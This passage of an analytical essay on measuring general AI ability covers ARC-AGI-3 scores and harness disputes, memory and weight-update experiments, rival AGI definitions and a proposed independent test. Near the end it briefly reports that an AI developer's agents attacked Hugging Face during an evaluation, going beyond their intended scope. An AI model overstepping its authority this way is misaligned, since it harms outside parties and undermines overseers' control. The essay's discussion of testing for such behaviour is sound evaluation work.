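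Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his group's work. He now thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic's scientists had chosen the family of enzymes and given the agents five examples, and four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin.

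Other explanations are possible. Research groups often reach the same result independently, especially when they use the same public data. Some of Mestre's earlier work may also have been public. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent application on several reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The agents could have found the enzymes in the published application without drawing on anyone's private conversations, though this wouldn't by itself explain how they found the repeats.

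The finished report would look much the same in all these cases, so readers can't tell from it who deserves the credit. Anthropic could publish the exact prompts and the agents' logs, which would show how much direction the scientists gave. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first told Claude about the repeats. If that model found them, leaked training data couldn't be the explanation, but a failure would leave the question open because the older model might be less capable.

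## Learning an unfamiliar domain during the task

"Any goal" includes goals in domains that no training data covers. An electricity supplier may have introduced a new kind of tariff last week, or a factory may run a machine it built in-house. An agent can't recall how such things work, so it has to learn during the task. This ability is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, which was also a problem in the enzyme dispute.

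### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition adjusts for what the system knows at the start (its *priors*), how much practice it gets (its *experience*) and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. Without these adjustments, a developer could reach almost any score on the tested tasks by adding training data or built-in knowledge, and the system might still be useless at all other tasks.

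Suppose two agents learn to run the heating in an unusual building, and both cut the heating bill by a fifth. One practised on 10,000 simulated copies of the building, while the other had a week with the real controls. They are equally skilled at this task, but the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, as long as it didn't start with more relevant knowledge, such as the boiler's manual.

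Nobody can list everything a language model already knows. Chollet therefore designed his test to require only knowledge that nearly all people share, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. In the first edition, ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Both editions provide all the necessary information at the start, which seldom happens in real work.

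### A game without instructions

In the third edition, the player has to find the information. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of original games. At each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, this can be one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object it controls or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

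One of the public games, ls20, is a maze. A newcomer might learn it like this:

1. The player presses a key and one block moves. It now knows which object it controls and what that key does.
2. The block stops at a wall, so the player learns which colour it can't cross.
3. The block lands on a switch, and an icon far away on the screen changes. A player that watches only the cells around its block will conclude that the switch does nothing.
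4. The player notices that the icon resembles a pattern at the exit and guesses that the two must match. It uses the switch until they do, then goes to the exit. The level ends, which confirms the guess.

The first three steps are exploration and building a model of the game. The fourth is setting a goal and planning how to reach it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that people need about ten actions to win the opening level. Pressing keys at random wins it about once in 355 attempts.

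The score for a completed level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among testers who completed the level. If people take 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at 50. Taking fewer actions than people earns only a small bonus, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels have more weight. In a six-level game, the first level counts once, the second twice, and so on, for a total weight of 21. If a model matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and then gets stuck, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, about 23%.

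Counting the actions a system takes distinguishes learning from exhaustive search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that records every state it has visited and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games without learning anything. The time a model spends thinking about each move doesn't add to the count.

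A score of 100% doesn't represent an average person's performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The baseline for a level leaves out those who failed. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that this guarantees high human scores, while the squaring penalizes anything below them.

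### The scores

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games. The table gives results from a minimal harness that every model can use and from one that uses features designed by the model's developer.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
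| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.26% | 97.72% |

The March figure is from the April revision of the foundation's paper, and the Opus 5 figure is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two Astra scores, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high". At "high" in the Standard harness, it scored 54.8%. The Fable 5.2 scores, from *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), are also at "high", and at that setting Fable did considerably better than Astra in the Standard harness.

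By late November 2026, more models had reached the top of ARC Prize's *Results* list, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The list doesn't name the harness, but its figures for GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 match those from the Provider Adapter. Other recent models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from supplied examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to find the rule by acting.

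Some of the early difficulty may have come from reading the screen. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in several forms. When the frame was a table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and in six when it also had a description of the objects and could run Python. He tried each form only once. *DiG-bench* (2026) also supports this explanation. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, though the rewriting also changed some of the puzzles.

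In its paper, the foundation disputes that perception was the obstacle. In one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, although the frames arrived in the same format. But that harness let the model run Python on its record of past frames, which could have helped it read them.

### What the second harness keeps between moves

In the Standard harness, a model receives a record of earlier moves and the notes it wrote in its replies, but not the private reasoning that came before each reply. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so this limit leaves room for about 40 frames at most.

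The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a condensed version. It adds no strategies for the games.

In ls20, a model might reason that the switch changed the icon and that the icon probably has to match the exit, then reply only "up". In the Standard harness, it would have to work this out again on the next move unless it had written it down. With the adapter, it could continue from its earlier reasoning. Astra took notes in the Standard harness, using its own shorthand. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction.

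OpenAI argues that the adapter score should count because its models are trained to work with retained reasoning and have it in ChatGPT and Codex. Human testers also remember why they made their last move. With the adapter's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. Chollet largely agreed with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers general settings fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test, but he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

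ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. The organisation believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. A common harness also makes models comparable, and Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter retains, so they can't check what the model carried forward.

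The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, well above its best score in the Standard harness, and concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning.

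Another row of ARC Prize's results suggests a different explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off but 17.5% at "low" effort. With private reasoning off, a model must do any reasoning in its visible reply, which even the Standard harness keeps. If that is what happened, both results show how much a model's score depends on having access to its earlier reasoning.

The case for counting the adapter score is stronger, because the harness supplied no knowledge of the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but Fable 5.2 has since been scored with one too. The ability belongs to the model and its memory together, as it would in use. The Standard score is still the right one to compare with July's results.

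A harness that people designed around the games would be a different case. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 did much better in one game but still scored 0% in another. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports a score of 99.9 for Claude Opus 5 with a harness that writes down and tests rules, but that score is for the 25 public games, which are easier than the unpublished games on which Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

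With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won, but now finds that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

### Practice on similar games

The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% took about six months. Models may have become better at learning, or they may have practised on similar games. Under Chollet's definition, such practice would count as extra experience and would lower their learning efficiency.

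The foundation believes that practice inflated scores on the first two editions of ARC. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful attempts, millions of times if necessary. As evidence, the foundation's paper cites a run by Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice.

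For the third edition, the designers made the unpublished games differ from the public ones. They also compared games in pairs. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. These precautions make it hard to memorise answers, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other puzzle games, where it could pick up useful habits such as trying every key once.

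Nobody appears to have published a test of this explanation for ARC-AGI-3. The clearest test would compare two versions of a model, one trained on such games and one not, and only a developer could run it. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within about ten weeks, which could have happened whether or not practice on such games helped. Even if practice played no part, the games have fixed rules and a definite end, whereas in the school a radiator may respond an hour late and the supplier can change its mind.

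### Context, notes and weights

A model loses what it learns in one of these games when the game ends, unless something saves it. An agent can store what it learns in three places.

The *context window* is the text a model can read at once. If the school's agent finds that the supplier requires 90 days' notice, it can use that fact while the fact stays in the window, but the model itself doesn't change. A note in a file doesn't change the model either. It lasts longer than the context window, but next year's agent can use it only if this year's agent wrote it and next year's agent reads the file.

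*Weights* are the internal numbers that training adjusts. If an agent's weights changed after it worked on 50 supply contracts, it might get better at spotting notice periods in a new contract without looking anything up. But changing weights takes computing power and can damage other skills. In one case, practice on mathematics undid a model's gains in science.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compared keeping notes with updating weights as ways to learn the same tasks. They gave each agent 200 problems in a fixed order, built from 25 puzzles in the first edition of ARC. Each puzzle came up eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. For each problem, an agent could ask for up to eight examples and make up to eight wrong attempts. It lost one point for each example or wrong attempt, and all 16 if it failed to solve the problem.

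After the 200 problems, the researchers stopped the learning and tested each agent on new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never met. They compared it with a copy whose memory they wiped before every problem:

saving = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory) / cost with memory wiped

If the wiped copy spends an average of 8 points per problem and the other spends 6, the saving is 25%.

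| What the agent keeps | Model | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples it has paid for | GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | −2% |
| A tested program for each puzzle | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |
| Its own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 12% | 0% |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| A tested program for each puzzle | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| Changed weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

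When GLM was left to take its own notes, it did worse than a simple program that replayed old examples, and its 12% saving was within the margin of error. Notes helped on familiar puzzles when experts told the model to check, save and reuse one program per puzzle. The only clear saving on new puzzles came from changing the weights. A program that solves one puzzle does not help with another, and any general advice in the notes made no measurable difference.

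Qwen got that 29%, however, by imitating GLM, which had expert guidance that Qwen never saw and showed Qwen what to do in the situations it reached. A form of reinforcement learning and a method in which Qwen learned from its own outputs both failed. So the result shows that a skill learned through weight changes can transfer to new puzzles, but not that an agent can gain such a skill from its own experience. Variety also seems to help, since weight training improved results on new puzzles further when the same model served two or four users, each with 25 different puzzles.

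The two models are fairly small and were tested on only one sequence of puzzles, and larger models may take better notes. Notes can be valuable when the same task returns. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after reading manuals written by GPT-5.6. The figure is the vendor's own, and the manuals covered the same games used in the test. An agent with a similar manual for one school's boilers and contract could save a lot of time there next year, but it might be no better prepared for a hospital.

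## Whether current systems can be said to have these capabilities

An agent that does well at a school but not at a hospital may have general ability under one definition of AGI but not another, because the best-known definitions treat goal decomposition and cross-domain reasoning very differently.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The newspaper Business Standard divides this into two requirements: the system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing every action. The first requires breadth but not the ability to combine knowledge across domains. A collection of separate programs, each better than people at one occupation, could meet it even if none of them could connect the school's heating with its supply contract. The second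 requires goal decomposition, because the system has to find its own subgoals. The definition leaves unclear which humans the system must outperform and whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages.

Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale in 2023. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains that it runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and that it grades narrow and general systems separately. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The researchers graded what a system can do, whatever its method, and treated autonomy as a separate question, so a system could rank highly even if people still broke down its goals for it. They rated ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging", meaning they match or somewhat exceed an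 unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. But they didn't specify which tasks to use, how many a general system must master, or how to measure the human level, so two examiners could give the same model different grades.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, which come from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built on more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

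| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Planning, the item closest to goal decomposition, is worth one point of the 100, and GPT-5 earned it. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days must count towards two cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to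 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The question states every constraint and doesn't require the system to carry out the plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no separate points for cross-domain reasoning. Their knowledge questions cover physics, economics, history and other subjects one at a time. They note that many tasks draw on several abilities (following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and memory), but using several abilities together doesn't show whether a system can connect two subjects. They also deliberately left out specialised professional skills.

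GPT-5's lowest score was zero, for storing new long-term memories. The test questions include recalling an address from earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained that week. An agent that kept notes in a file might pass some of them, so the score depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system, as in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows and search tools hide a missing ability, and suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The *Continual-ARC* experiment partly supports this view, since notes helped with familiar puzzles but made little difference with new ones.

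These scores are old. GPT-5 also got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the newer model would do better, but adaptation is worth only one point. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely limited.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

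Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the best-known claim that AGI has arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science reports that he told reporters people may look back in a few years and decide that AGI arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model. Asked for his own view, he said "I think we're there" but left readers to judge for themselves, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI didn't formally repeat the claim in its launch materials. Earlier in the year, Brockman had put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

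His best argument is about using computers. He told the website Stratechery that for two years developers had to write a separate connector for each piece of software, and an AI couldn't use software that offered no way to connect. According to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), he thinks Astra can now operate almost any program much as a person does. This removes a real barrier to breadth, since so much office work happens on a screen, but an agent that can operate an accounting program can't necessarily do the accounts.

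Astra's test results are mixed. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows with several steps. These results show progress towards the charter's definition, but OpenAI would have to report how well people do the same work to show that a system outperforms humans.

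OpenAI has a more relevant test, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the system card. The newsletter rightly adds that this omission doesn't disprove the claim. A high score wouldn't have proved it either, because GDPval consists of one-shot tasks, which fall well short of a job that someone holds for months.

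According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman also described AGI to reporters as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No experiment could show whether a spiritual concept had arrived. If he means AGI as the charter defines it, resolving the dispute would require evidence that OpenAI hasn't supplied, but if he means his own impression, the dispute is about how to define AGI.

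Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AGI is "very poorly defined" but "sort of" here (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He is right about the definition, but that makes his second claim hard to assess. OpenAI itself has used very different standards. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit, and the two companies ended the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments in April 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues object to profit as a measure because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

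Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, used an even easier standard. He said AI had already achieved AGI, meaning that an agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone who agreed with him about what agents can do might still deny that this is AGI.

Some academics also hold that current models are generally intelligent. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, comparing language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but already general-purpose. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors made a similar claim in *Nature* in 2026.

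The strongest argument for this position is that people are the only accepted example of general intelligence, and no person is good at everything. An accountant would fail at nearly all of GDPval's 44 occupations, and specialists outperform her at most economically valuable work. If she still counts as generally intelligent, a model that handles more subjects than she does, despite some silly mistakes, has a good claim to count too.

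This argument depends on the standard applied to people, and it's a useful corrective to definitions that no individual could meet. But it compares only what the accountant and the language model know today. In a year at a school office, the accountant would learn the building, the supplier and the head teacher's habits without anyone preparing a training set. The model starts with far more knowledge, but usually keeps what it learns on the job only as notes. Whether it counts as her equal depends on how much weight is given to learning.

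### Why others deny it

The ARC Prize Foundation agrees that Astra reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3 but denies that this proves AGI. The benchmark's games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic, meaning that nothing outside the game matters and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This objection is about evidence, and more tests in less orderly settings could answer it.

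Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the most general objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the *Nature* essay. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that people who say it has arrived have lowered the standard to good scores on known tests. They also argue that a language model only approximates intelligence statistically.

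The point about robustness is strong. Models that can solve research problems in mathematics have failed the car-wash question, and some models have lost most of their score after small changes to a puzzle. The point about statistical approximation is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support it with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that definition measures only how much reward an agent earns in a range of environments. A statistical approximation that earned as much as a person would get the same score. To exclude it, they would need a definition based on the mechanism, and then performance alone could not show whether a system is intelligent.

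Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the three, also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he was impressed by Astra, calling it a genuine advance by several accounts, and welcomed its use of explicit written models of the games. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is.

Marcus's best argument, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, is that people who infer general ability from success in mathematics commit the *fallacy of composition*, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Mathematics is also a special case because a program can check proofs and generate unlimited practice problems with correct answers, but nobody can do the same for a military strategy. He therefore expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended work.

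The transfer experiments partly support Marcus, since practice in one domain didn't reliably help in others. OpenAI's figures for research tasks fit his position less well, because its agents weren't consistently better at work that can be checked automatically. To its credit, his position can be proved wrong. He said he'd be surprised if Astra managed even five out of ten on a bet he made in 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

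Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and don't acquire a good model of the physical world. He has also argued that long answers will almost always go wrong if every token carries a fixed chance of taking the answer off course. Like the 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation, this argument doesn't account for recovery from mistakes. His argument about the physical world has held up better, since robots still do badly at household tasks.

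LeCun also questions the word "general". He thinks people are specialists too, and consider themselves general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they would fail at. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says much the same in Scientific American, and adds that abilities can conflict. The flexibility that helps young children learn quickly, for example, also makes them bad at long-term planning. If "general" means able to solve every problem, both are right, and the no-free-lunch theorem also rules out such a system. But experiments can still show employers whether one system handles a wider range of work than another.

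### A test that could support the claim

Such an experiment has to fix the class of goals first. Suppose a developer claims that its agent can solve the operating problems of small public organisations, such as schools, libraries and clinics, when a competent consultant would need about 30 hours. The test might run like this:

1. Examiners with no ties to the developer publish the class of goals and the way they will draw from it.
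2. The developer hands over the finished model and harness. Only then do the examiners collect real requests and draw from them by lot, so no one could have trained the agent on them.
3. Specialists confirm that each request needs at least three domains. For the school, these might be heating, tariffs and contract law.
4. Whoever made the request writes down the unstated constraints and seals the list. This stops anyone from inventing a constraint later to fail an answer they dislike.
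5. The agent works alone within a fixed budget. Staff answer its questions as they would answer a consultant's, but don't correct its plan or restart it when it gets stuck.
6. Consultants attempt the same requests with the same information and budget.
7. Graders judge both sets of work without knowing which is which, then open the sealed lists.

Step 7 is the hardest to do well. A lower electricity bill takes a year to confirm, so the graders would often have to judge a plan instead of its result, and a lenient grader would pass bad plans. Including many requests whose results arrive within weeks would help.

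Two additions would show where an agent's failures come from. The examiners could supply an expert's table of subgoals with some of the requests, to see how much of the difficulty comes from splitting the goal. They could also test the agent on each domain separately. If it answers 95% of questions correctly in each of three domains and its errors are independent, it should get all three right about 86% of the time. A 60% success rate on requests that need all three would point to a problem with combining them.

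The scoring also has to penalize broken constraints. Suppose an agent earns one point for a success, earns nothing for an ordinary failure and loses five points for breaking a constraint. An agent that succeeds at 85% of goals and breaks a constraint in 5% averages 0.60 points per goal. A more cautious agent that succeeds at 75% and breaks a constraint in 1% averages 0.70. Without the penalty, the first agent would have scored higher. The examiners should set the penalty according to how much harm a breach would do, and they should set it before they see any results.

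Some of the goals should be impossible, because an agent is most likely to exceed its authority when nothing permitted works. OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. If the task is impossible, the model should explain why it can't be done.

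### How many goals it would take

A small test can't reliably separate a good agent from a very good one. On a test of 20 goals, an agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed at 18 or more about 21% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 90% will succeed at 16 or fewer about 13% of the time.

Suppose the examiners want a pass mark that an 80% agent reaches no more than one time in 20. The table shows the lowest such mark and the chance that a 90% agent reaches it, assuming the goals are independent.

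| Goals | Pass mark | An 80% agent passes | A 90% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1% | 12% |
| 50 | 45 | 5% | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 5% | 88% |
| 200 | 170 | 4% | 99% |

About 100 goals are enough to test whether an agent beats a fixed rate of 80%. A comparison with consultants needs more, because chance affects their score too. If the consultants succeed at 80% of their goals and the agent succeeds at 90% of a different set, each set needs about 200 goals for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 30 hours per goal, that is 6,000 hours of consultants' time, or nearly four years of work for one person. Giving both sides the same goals would reduce the number of goals needed somewhat, since some of the variation in difficulty would cancel out.

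Running the agent several times on each goal is much cheaper, but it doesn't replace new goals. An agent that fails once because it doesn't understand tariffs will probably fail again. If r is the correlation between runs on the same goal, the number of independent results is in effect

(goals × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × r)

With 100 goals, five runs each and r = 0.6, the 500 runs are worth about 147 separate goals.

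Running an agent five times on each goal also helps distinguish consistent failures from random ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time might always solve 80% of goals and never solve the rest. Or it might have an 80% chance on every goal, in which case it would succeed in all five runs on only about 33% of them. The first agent is more useful because a school can learn which requests to give it.

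### What existing tests cover

Several existing tests already meet some of these conditions.

| Test | Conditions it meets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unpublished goals, no human help, a limit on actions, a human comparison | All goals are games, with no unstated constraints |
| METR's time horizons | Goals set by outsiders, repeated runs, human working times | Most tasks are in software and related fields |
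| FDE-Gym | Constraints that the agent has to find | One kind of work, building systems to order |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | OpenAI runs the test itself, and the tasks are one-shot |
| Shadow evaluations | Unseen questions, a fixed budget, expert graders | Only two questions, and people had to fix the harness |
| Remote Labor Index | Real paid projects, no human help, comparison with a freelancer's work | No separate penalty for broken constraints |

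Of these, the Remote Labor Index would be the easiest to extend. Its 240 projects are more than enough to distinguish a score of 80% from one of 90%. Examiners would need to collect new projects after the developer finished the agent, choose ones that combine several domains, and ask each client for a sealed list of constraints. Shadow evaluations would be harder to enlarge because each one needs researchers with an unpublished paper.
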